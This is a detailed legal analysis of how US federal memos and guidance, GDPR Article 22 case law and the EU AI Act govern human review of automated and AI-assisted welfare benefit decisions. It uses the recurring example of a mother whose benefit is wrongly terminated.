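An individual cannot sue simply because an agency broke the memo. A footnote states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and M-24-10 contained the same words. The mother would need to sue under another law, such as the APA. She could then point to a missing test or impact assessment as evidence that the department had not adequately examined its model, but a court would not have to treat the omission as decisive. The budget office can demand records of compliance, but the memo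 gives applicants no way to make it do so.

The memo also does not bind the states. It applies to AI used "by or on behalf of" federal agencies, which includes a federal contractor's tool but probably not software a state uses to run its own SNAP office. Michigan's MiCARA and Nevada's scoring system therefore fall outside it. M-24-10 encouraged federal agencies to consider its safeguards when they set conditions for grants, but M-25-21 does not.

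### Federal guidance to the states

The Biden administration addressed states separately. On April 29, 2024, the agriculture and health departments each published guidance on AI in the benefits programs they fund. USDA's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was much clearer about denials than either White House memo. It said that "AI systems should not directly make adverse decisions", and that a trained person should check each recommended denial, cut or penalty and be accountable for it. Merely confirming that a batch of cases had run would not be enough. This standard would rule out a queue of terminations that take effect unless someone cancels them.

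Under the framework, reviewers should also have a manageable workload, the authority to override the tool, and the knowledge to calculate a benefit without it. USDA advised states to watch staff at work for signs of automation bias, and to stop using the AI if people were accepting its output without proper scrutiny. It also told states to explain the main reasons for an adverse decision and to have a human handle the first stage of any appeal.

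The framework placed text-recognition software for scanned documents among the lower-risk uses, which was a weakness because a misread pay stub can lead to a denial.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) offered similar advice for programs such as Medicaid. HHS (2024) identified two workplace causes of automation bias: a pace of work that prevents meaningful review, and penalties for employees who question the system. It also presumed that sorting cases before they reach a worker could affect people's rights. But HHS described its recommendations as "not mandatory", so a state could ignore them.

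Both documents carried out a 2023 executive order on AI and drew on M-24-10. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 that April. Copies of the guidance are still online, and states can follow it voluntarily. USDA is not allowed to rely on guidance missing from its official portal, except to establish historical facts.

For SNAP, the more important document is USDA's memo on automation, first issued in January 2024 and revised in February 2025, after the change of administration. Its approval requirement is broader than the White House memo, M-25-21, in one respect, because it covers technologies that "use logic to flag" cases for extra review, even if they do not learn from data. A rules-based error checker could therefore need federal approval even though it would not count as AI under M-25-21.

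That approval process does not replace the 2024 framework. The memo does not require a person to validate every adverse recommendation. SNAP's merit staffing rules provide some of that protection, at least while they remain in place. The memo also notes that guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute authorizes it or a contract includes it, so a recipient would have difficulty enforcing it.

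### Compliance after the April 2026 deadline

Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document their safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported uneven progress in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. NASA said it had complied, but its inventory showed an independent review was unfinished. Five departments had neither replied nor posted updated inventories: Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security and HHS, which runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid.

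The State Department's inventory listed two remaining high-impact uses and gave no information about an appeals process for either. People may have had a way to appeal, but the public could not confirm it.

The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified an AI records system as not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. These changes may have been correct, since office software often has no direct effect on anyone's rights. But they show that an agency can resolve a compliance problem by reclassifying a tool instead of adding safeguards.

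Disagreements over whether a tool is high-impact are more serious when the tool looks for fraud. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later examined a pilot, missing from the agency's inventory, that was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted a recommendation to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

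Among the agencies that pay benefits, Veterans Affairs reported 90 high-impact uses in operation and filled in the compliance information for all of them. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. FedScoop's examples are medical, such as software that helps review colonoscopy results, and its count does not separate health care from disability pay decisions.

Social Security publishes a compliance plan and a list of its AI uses on a page titled *Super intelligence at Social Security*. An older list from the Social Security Administration (2024) describes a model that predicts which disability applications are very likely to succeed and already have medical evidence available. The agency processes those first. Nobody loses a claim because of the score alone, so the agency could argue that it is not a principal basis for any denial. But the score affects how long people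 wait, and an applicant with an unusual condition may wait longer because her case does not resemble earlier successful ones.

The agency also plans to improve a tool called Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. The fund, which pays for federal technology projects, says the agency is doing this because medical records are increasingly complex and staff is limited. Such a tool could contribute to a denial even if it doesn't recommend one.

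Staff shortages could make human oversight harder to maintain. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at USDA, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was speaking about AI tasks in general, not decisions on food aid or other benefits (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run unsupervised only with strong risk management and network safeguards.

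His comment does not change USDA policy or the staffing rules for state SNAP offices. If a federal agency wanted to remove human oversight from a high-impact benefits tool because of staff cuts, its chief AI officer would have to issue a waiver explaining why oversight would unacceptably impede critical operations or increase overall risk.

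## Solely automated decisions: Article 22 of the GDPR

European Union law comes closer than US law to requiring a human decision-maker. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 to almost any organization that handles personal data, including a town's housing benefit office. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. Individuals can enforce this right, unlike the White House memo M-25-21, and it protects first-time applicants as well as people who already receive a benefit. But one of its exceptions covers decisions authorized by national law, so each country's legislature largely decides whether to allow them.

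### The three conditions

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, divides Article 22 into three conditions:

- there is a decision about an individual;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing;
- it has legal effects on that person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

Benefit decisions easily meet the third condition. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that became the European Data Protection Board, issued guidelines on Article 22 in 2018. The guidelines give the grant or denial of child or housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. The effect does not have to be adverse. The EU's separate directive on police data refers to an "adverse legal effect", but Article 22 omits "adverse", so on a plain reading it covers automated approvals too. Medicaid's renewal rules, by contrast, make it easier for software to approve than to deny.

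"Automated processing" is a much broader term than AI. M-25-21 excludes most rules engines, but Article 22 covers any software that handles personal data. Suppose the mother of two lives in the EU and receives housing benefit. Article 22 applies if a rules engine mistakes two weeks' pay for one week's and ends her benefit with no official involved.

Most disputes concern the other two conditions: whether an official's involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated, and which step in the process counts as the decision.

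### A right that works as a prohibition

The words "right not to be subject to" a decision can be read in two ways. They could give the mother a right to object, which would let the agency automate its decisions until she uses that right. They could also prohibit the agency from automating its decisions unless an exception applies.

The first reading, that people must invoke Article 22 to be protected by it, has some support in the GDPR's structure. The article comes right after the right to object, in a chapter of rights that people mostly have to exercise. But the Working Party chose the second reading, that Article 22 prohibits these decisions by default. The GDPR's introductory text says such decisions "should be allowed" in listed circumstances, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. One of those circumstances is the person's explicit consent, and there would be little point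 in asking for consent if silence were enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, took the same view in 2023. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* summarizes the result as a "prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody invokes it. People whose housing benefit stops may not know that software made the decision, so a right they had to invoke would protect few of them.

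### What makes human involvement meaningful

An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having someone sign the software's output. The Working Party's guidelines prohibit organizations from fabricating human involvement. An official who routinely applies a system's results without influencing them does not count as human involvement. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

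Each requirement rules out a different kind of weak review. A clerk who must get a manager's permission for every override lacks real authority. A clerk who can't calculate the benefit without the software may lack the competence to notice the software's mistakes. Even an official with authority and competence could give a weak review if the screen shows only "income above limit" and leaves out the pay stub and the mother's note about holiday shifts.

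Courts have started to ask for proof that human review is meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of Uber drivers who had lost access to the app after Uber's software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role was more than symbolic. A benefits agency that relies on human review should therefore expect to produce records of what its officials examined and how often they changed the result.

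The Dutch data protection authority published more practical guidance on human intervention in 2025, after consulting the public. It warns that time pressure, lack of knowledge and an unclear interface can affect what a reviewer does. The organization therefore has to design the whole job, including the screen, workload and training, as well as appoint a reviewer. The guidance sets no minimum time per case, and no fixed minimum would suit both a one-page wage check and a disputed disability claim.

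Article 22 does not apply if an official genuinely decides the mother's case. If software decides it lawfully under an exception, she can then ask an official to review the decision. The Working Party expects that official, too, to assess all the relevant data, including anything she adds.

If an agency improves its review just enough for it to count as meaningful, the mother loses her Article 22 right to have a person reconsider the decision, even though the software may still strongly influence the official who makes it. She keeps the GDPR's general rights to obtain her data and correct mistakes in it. The EU AI Act also contains a separate right to explanation that does not depend on full automation.

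### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

One organization's system may produce a score that a person in another organization acts on. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* case, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The score estimated how likely the applicant was to repay.

The applicant asked SCHUFA to provide information about the score and delete some data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. The applicant sued, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

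The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* show the CJEU's reasoning. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as mere preparation and avoid Article 22. The applicant could then ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

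The CJEU's ruling did not define "draws strongly". The court found a refusal rate of almost 100 percent among people with poor scores sufficient, but it set no minimum. The phrase resembles the "principal basis" standard in M-25-21. An American agency whose use of a tool meets the M-25-21 standard must take precautions such as testing the tool, whereas a European agency whose decisions draw strongly on a score needs an exception to use the score at all.

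The facts of *SCHUFA* are similar to those of a welfare agency that buys scores from a vendor. If the agency's officials almost always refuse applicants who score above 70, the vendor's scoring may be an automated decision even though an official signs every refusal. It is less clear how *SCHUFA* applies to an agency that calculates its own scores, because there is no second organization and the agency already holds the information needed to explain the scores.

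### Austria's profiles of jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system that raised this problem. The system used past cases to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work. People with at least a 66 percent chance of working for 90 days in the next seven months went into a high group. Those with less than a 25 percent chance of working for 180 days in the next two years went into a low group. Everyone else went into a middle group, where the AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive help, such as training.

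A published version of the model lowered the estimate for women, and again for women with caring duties, but not for men with the same duties. If the mother lost her supermarket job, both adjustments would lower her estimate. The AMS's defenders said the model described real disadvantages in the labor market. That may have been true, but relying on the same figures could then limit the help that might have reduced those disadvantages.

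Counsellors could change the group, and the AMS said they made the final decision. The Austrian data protection authority was not persuaded, and in August 2020 it ordered the AMS to stop using the system from January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in December 2020. It accepted that counsellors made the final decision, and found that Article 22 did not apply merely because they might adopt the results without question.

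In December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that the AMS's own scoring could be an automated decision if the result largely determined which group the counsellor chose. It sent the case back for the lower court to establish how much counsellors actually relied on the system.

The ruling extends the reasoning of *SCHUFA* to cases where one public body both produces the score and makes the decision. It binds only Austrian courts, but the same argument applies elsewhere. A public agency shouldn't be able to avoid Article 22 by calling the scoring "preparation" and the signature "the decision", just as a credit agency shouldn't be able to avoid it by leaving the final sign-off to a bank.

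Reliance is hard to prove. If counsellors change 3 percent of the system's results, they may be accepting whatever they see, or the system may be right 97 percent of the time. A randomized test that hides the result in some cases, like the one described for loan applications, could help show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear whether the ruling applies when a score decides only which files officials open first. Choosing a file for a routine check may not significantly affect anyone, but the case for applying Article 22 is stronger if the agency suspends payments during the check.

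### The exception for decisions authorized by law

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, and when EU or national law authorizes them and provides suitable safeguards. A welfare agency rarely has a contract with a claimant. Consent is usually unavailable too, because it must be freely given, and someone who needs the money to pay rent can hardly refuse. Agencies therefore depend on authorization by law.

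A national law that permits solely automated decisions must also protect the people affected. Article 22 spells out minimum safeguards only for decisions based on contracts or consent, but in *SCHUFA* the CJEU read similar ones into the exception for national law. People must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. The law must also require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce and correct errors. German law had rules on credit scoring, and Michalsons, a South African law firm, notes that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether they qualified under the exception.

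An agency also may not base a solely automated decision on sensitive information, such as health data, unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. This limit could affect almost every disability claim but would seldom affect a simple wage calculation.

Countries have used the exception differently. Germany has one rule for general administration and a more permissive one for social benefits, while France is stricter about explanations, appeals and models that keep learning.

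| Law | When software may decide alone | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act | A legal provision allows it, and the agency has neither discretion nor room for judgment | The agency must consider important facts the person supplies that the automated process would miss |
| Germany, section 31a of Social Code Book X | Nothing calls for an official to handle the individual case | The same duty to consider facts |
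| France, article 47 of the 1978 data protection law | Individual administrative decisions in general, but not decisions on administrative appeals | No sensitive data; the decision must disclose the use of an algorithm, and the agency must be able to explain in detail how it worked |

Section 35a distinguishes fixed rules from judgment in much the same way as *Heckler v. Campbell*. Section 31a covers most social benefits and does not mention discretion, although a decision that requires discretion will usually need an official. The main protection in Section 31a is the duty to consider facts. If the mother writes that her December pay included holiday shifts that have ended, the agency can't ignore this because its form has no box for temporary work.

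Fixed rules prevent arbitrary choices, but they don't correct a wrong wage figure, so a benefit recipient needs a chance to point out the error. German social law normally requires an agency to hear someone before it reduces her benefits. But the agency can skip that step when it adjusts an income-related benefit to changed circumstances, as it does after her pay rises. It may also omit reasons from an automatically produced decision if the circumstances don't call for them, although she can demand them within a year. She can still object to the decision, but normally only within a month.

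Under French law, a fully automated decision is void if it fails to disclose that an algorithm produced it. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can change its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This prevents an agency from relying solely on a risk model that continually retrains itself on new fraud cases. The ruling may still allow a model that the agency trains once, checks and leaves unchanged, if officials can explain in detail how it was applied to the person.

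France is not stricter in every way, since its law does not limit automation to decisions without discretion. In the Netherlands, the general exception for public bodies instead excludes decisions based on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as reliability or economic situation. A Dutch agency could therefore use the exception for a rules engine that compares recorded income with a limit, but not for a score that predicts dishonesty.

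### Challenging the decision and getting an explanation

People affected by an automated decision need enough information to challenge it, even when the decision is lawful. Article 15 of the GDPR lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

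In February 2025, the CJEU settled much of that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. Dun & Bradstreet refused to explain the check fully, citing trade secrets.

The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would meet the standard. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

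Such an explanation can be very useful for finding a factual mistake. If the agency tells the mother that her housing benefit would have continued if her monthly pay had been €1,935 instead of €3,870, she can see at once that the software doubled her pay. This is more informative than the score of 83 in the USDA loan example, which included no fact to dispute.

An explanation of what would have changed the result is less useful when the data are right and the model is wrong. Suppose a claimant learns from a tool that she would have passed with one fewer change of shifts in six months. She now knows what counted against her, but not whether shift changes are a good reason to doubt her claim. To contest their use, she would need evidence about how the agency had tested the model on other people.

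Trade secrecy is no longer an automatic defense, as the CJEU rejected any national rule that always denies access when a secret is at stake. A company that says disclosure would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then balances the two sides' interests. This procedure resembles the protective order proposed in Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, but a European claimant can start with a free complaint to a regulator, without a lawsuit already under way.

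The explanation may still come too late. An organization normally has a month to answer a request under Article 15 and may take two more if the request is complex. A German claimant who asks for an explanation on the day her benefit stops could receive it after her one-month deadline to object has passed. She would be wise to object first and add her reasons later. The agency could avoid the problem by including the wage figure and the calculation in its original notice.

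The GDPR's remedies also differ from a benefits appeal. A data protection authority can order an agency to stop using a system, and a court can award compensation for harm. But the authority does not decide how much housing benefit the mother is due, so she still has to appeal through the benefits system to recover the money.

### The proposed reform

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in November as part of the Digital Omnibus package, would change Article 22. It would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organizations may make them under the same three conditions as now: contract, consent and authorization by law.

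This change might have little immediate effect on an agency acting under national law, since the agency would still need a law with safeguards. The risk is that courts, which usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, might apply conditions attached to a permission more leniently. Removing the word "right" would also weaken the argument that doubtful cases should be decided in the individual's favor.

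The proposal would make a clearer difference to businesses, which could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. A bank, for example, could justify an automated loan refusal as necessary for a contract without showing that its staff could not have made the decision.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, soon backed away from the broader change. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that the first compromise draft no longer contained the proposal to weaken Article 22. EDRi welcomed this but still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package.

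A narrower change returned in April, when the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) described a new version of Article 22 that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". An accompanying recital, a passage that guides interpretation, adopted the Commission's view of contracts. The draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated June 22, took the same approach. Its recital restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions and said that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it.

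Member states agreed their negotiating position four months later, on October 21, in document ST 14756/26. The June draft is therefore good evidence of their direction on Article 22, but not of the final wording. The public argument in October was mostly about other parts of the package. *AI* (2026), by the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, attacked a provision that would make it easier for companies to use personal data for AI.

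The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. A joint draft report by two of its committees, published in June, largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyzed more than 1,000 amendments that members have since proposed on the GDPR and the EU's online privacy rules. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate a common text with the Council. Until a new law takes effect, the present Article 22 and the CJEU's rulings on it still apply.

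The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. An organization may now make most significant decisions by software alone, which the old article generally prohibited, if it tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits, close to the old ones, remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. A British agency could therefore automate the mother's wage-based termination more easily than a disability decision. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

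## Human oversight as a design duty: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It sets rules for building and using these systems, but leaves the question of whether software may decide a case alone to Article 22 of the GDPR. The provider of a "high-risk" system (the company or agency that develops it) must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer (the body that uses it, such as a town's housing benefit office) must appoint people who are able to do so.

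### When a benefits system is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(a) covers AI intended for use by public authorities, or by companies acting on their behalf, to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets this list. Housing, unemployment, sickness and family benefits count as essential, but tax relief does not. The draft interprets point 5(a) as covering denials, although the point omits the word "deny". It interprets the point as covering approvals too, partly because an agency may later reclaim a benefit it granted by mistake.

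The draft guidelines came out on May 19, 2026, and the consultation ran until July 23, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank. No final version appears to have been published by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can authoritatively interpret the Act.

The Act applies only to AI, which it defines partly by the ability to infer from input how to produce an output. Its introductory text excludes software that simply carries out rules written by people. So a basic rules engine that mistakenly doubles the mother's pay probably falls outside the Act, as it does under the White House memo M-25-21. The boundary is not entirely clear, because a list of AI technologies that the EU added in July 2026 includes "expert and knowledge-based systems", some of which also apply rules written by people.

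The draft gives many examples from benefits work:

| What the AI tool does | Status in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, for how long and how much | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |
| Flags applications that may contain errors or fraud, for an official to investigate | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Assesses income support applications and puts them in order of priority | High-risk | It affects when people receive help |
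| Answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
| Points an official to relevant laws and internal guidelines | Exempt | It does not analyze the person's case |
| Summarizes medical reports that the official must also review | Exempt | It only organizes existing information |
| Chooses which office should handle an application | Outside point 5(a) | It does not evaluate eligibility |

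This broad reading would probably cover a model like the one the US Social Security Administration uses to find disability claims that are likely to succeed, because such a model affects how long people wait.

Human involvement does not change whether a use is on the list. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which adding a reviewer does not alter. A housing office whose officers sign every termination therefore has the same duties under the Act as one whose software sends them automatically. The Act does not have the loophole that human review creates in M-25-21.

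### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A tool on the list can still escape the high-risk rules if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- performs a preparatory task.

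The draft interprets these exemptions narrowly, because a tool should qualify only if it does not materially influence the decision. A tool that profiles people can never qualify, so a score predicting whether the mother will commit fraud is high-risk.

The same error-checking software may be exempt if it looks for inconsistencies in past decisions as part of an audit, but it is high-risk if it flags live applications. Michigan's MiCARA resembles the second use because it looks for errors before a worker approves a case.

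The exemption for medical summaries is harder to defend. It assumes that the official will review the relevant information in the reports, but an agency buys such a tool so that staff can read less. An official who reads only the summary will not notice that it omits an important scan. Under the draft, a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", yet this example depends heavily on such a requirement.

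Software that reads pay stubs is another difficult case. The Act's introductory text lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and copying wages from a scan into a form fits. Under the draft, however, a tool connected to a high-risk system loses the exemption if its outputs materially influence someone's case. The mother's wage figure could decide her case, so the software should count as high-risk if it sends that figure to an AI system that assesses eligibility. The answer is less clear if the figure goes to an ordinary rules engine, which is not AI.

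The provider decides whether an exemption applies, subject to supervision by national regulators. It must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, removed the requirement that the register include a summary of the provider's reasons. Regulators can still request the full assessment, but an advice group that suspects a tool is in the wrong category will have less information to work with.

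An agency can also become a provider. If it takes a general-purpose chatbot that was not high-risk and adapts it to assess housing benefit claims, Article 25 gives the agency the provider's duties, including those in Article 14.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 sets the design requirement for human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs.

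Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, including through a suitable interface. An audit a year later would not be enough by itself.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as the rules on data quality and accuracy. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. They can easily foresee that busy officials will approve recommendations without opening the file, so a good design should account for this.

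Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, identify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider could program the software not to prepare a termination until the officer has opened the pay stub, or tell the office to recheck a random sample of cases every week.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

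| Ability | What it could mean in a housing benefit office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | The officer knows that the tool is less accurate for people with changing shifts |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training shows the officer real cases in which colleagues accepted a wrong recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows that a score of 83 does not mean an 83 percent chance of fraud |
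| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can keep paying the benefit despite a recommendation to end it |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | The officer can halt a batch of terminations after finding an error |

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much a provider must do. The paragraph also concerns what overseers can do, not whether they do it, so a provider could supply a working override button that an officer never presses.

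The Act does not explain what a "safe state" means for benefits. Presumably current payments continue, but the office also needs staff who can assess new claims while the system is off.

Article 14 does not require a person to make or approve each benefits decision. For example, a system that ends people's housing benefit at the end of the month unless an officer intervenes could comply if the officer understands it, can reverse any result and can stop the whole batch. The office would also need to check whether Article 22 of the GDPR allows this use.

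Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Paragraph 5 shows that the EU's lawmakers could have required human confirmation of benefit decisions but chose not to.

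A second check can catch many more errors if it is independent of the first. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 of every 100 wrong matches. One reviewer would miss 40, but two working independently would both miss only 16. If the second trusts the first's decision, they still miss 40. Two 15-minute checks on each of 1,000 benefit terminations would take 500 hours, so an agency might reasonably reserve double review for cases involving disputed facts or accusations of dishonesty.

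### What the agency must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These criteria closely resemble those for meaningful human involvement under the GDPR. A housing office must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk to people's rights.

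But Article 26 leaves the agency free to organize its own staff and resources. It sets no maximum caseload and, unlike USDA's 2024 framework, does not call for a manageable one.

The July amendment weakened a separate duty in Article 4, which applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now support staff in developing it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so the people who oversee a high-risk system must still be competent and trained.

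If the agency uses a high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them, Article 26(11) requires it to tell those people. This duty applies even when their claims succeed. The Act's introductory text says the agency should explain the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. The Act does not require this information to appear in the decision letter. A sentence on the application form might be enough, although the mother may have forgotten it by the time her benefit stops two years later.

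Before first using the system, a public agency must assess its effects on fundamental rights under Article 27. The assessment must describe:

- how, how often and for how long the agency will use the system;
- who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The agency must send the results to the national regulator but does not need its approval. It must also put a summary in the EU database, which could help advice groups find out which tools an office uses. The European Union's amendment lets agencies reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment they may already have to do under the GDPR. This saves work, but an assessment focused on data security might barely cover wrongful terminations of benefits.

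Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 still applies if an official genuinely made the decision with the system's help.

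The mother has to ask for this explanation, whereas a SNAP office must send its reasons before it cuts benefits, without being asked. To make a request under Article 86, she must first realize that AI was involved. The article sets no deadline for the reply, and it doesn't postpone the termination or extend her time to appeal. She still depends on national law for a notice of reasons with the decision.

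A good notice would show her the wrong wage figure, and an explanation under Article 86 might add that software had read the figure from her pay stub and that the officer had relied on it. These details would help her show how the mistake happened and might alert the office to similar mistakes in other cases.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains the need for the law with the example of an application for public benefits, where it can be hard to tell whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone. But if a provider correctly claims an exemption under Article 6(3), the agency has no duty under Article 26(11) to disclose the tool, and Article 86 does not apply. A claimant whose medical summary left out a scan might never learn that software wrote the summary.

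People can complain to the national regulator about breaches of the Act, but they must appeal separately to recover a benefit, as under the GDPR. Each country decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An EU amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including benefits systems. The delay covers Article 14 and the agency's duties in Articles 26 and 27.

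Lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up supervisory bodies. If a provider follows an official EU standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. As of October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The others were still in development, so providers do not yet have an official standard for effective human oversight.

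If a system enters use before December 2, 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. The cutoff for entering use was originally August 2, 2026, as the European Commission notes in the draft guidelines, so the amendment gave agencies 16 more months to introduce tools that qualify for the 2030 deadline.

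A housing office that started using a scoring tool in November 2027 could send terminations based on the tool's scores for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules applied, as long as the tool's design did not change significantly. If the office introduced a newly designed tool a month later, it would have to comply immediately. Another town could buy the first tool in 2028 and still benefit from the delay, because under the amendment the delay depends on when the first unit of that type and model entered the market or went into use. It is less clear whether retraining the model on new cases would count as a significant design change.

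The date when claimants can start using Article 86 is also uncertain. The amendment did not postpone the article, so it formally took effect on August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a benefits system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The right is therefore probably unusable until then, and perhaps until 2030 for existing systems. A claimant could argue that Annex III already identifies the systems covered, but she would be safer relying on the GDPR and national law for now.

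### Whether overseers can do the job

Article 14 assumes that people can oversee a system effectively if its provider prepares them properly, but they may be bad at it even then. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, an officer sees few errors and gets little practice in finding them. Experiments suggest that knowing about automation bias does not necessarily prevent it. A formal overseer could even make things worse by making a weak tool look safe, or by giving the provider someone to blame when the tool is wrong.

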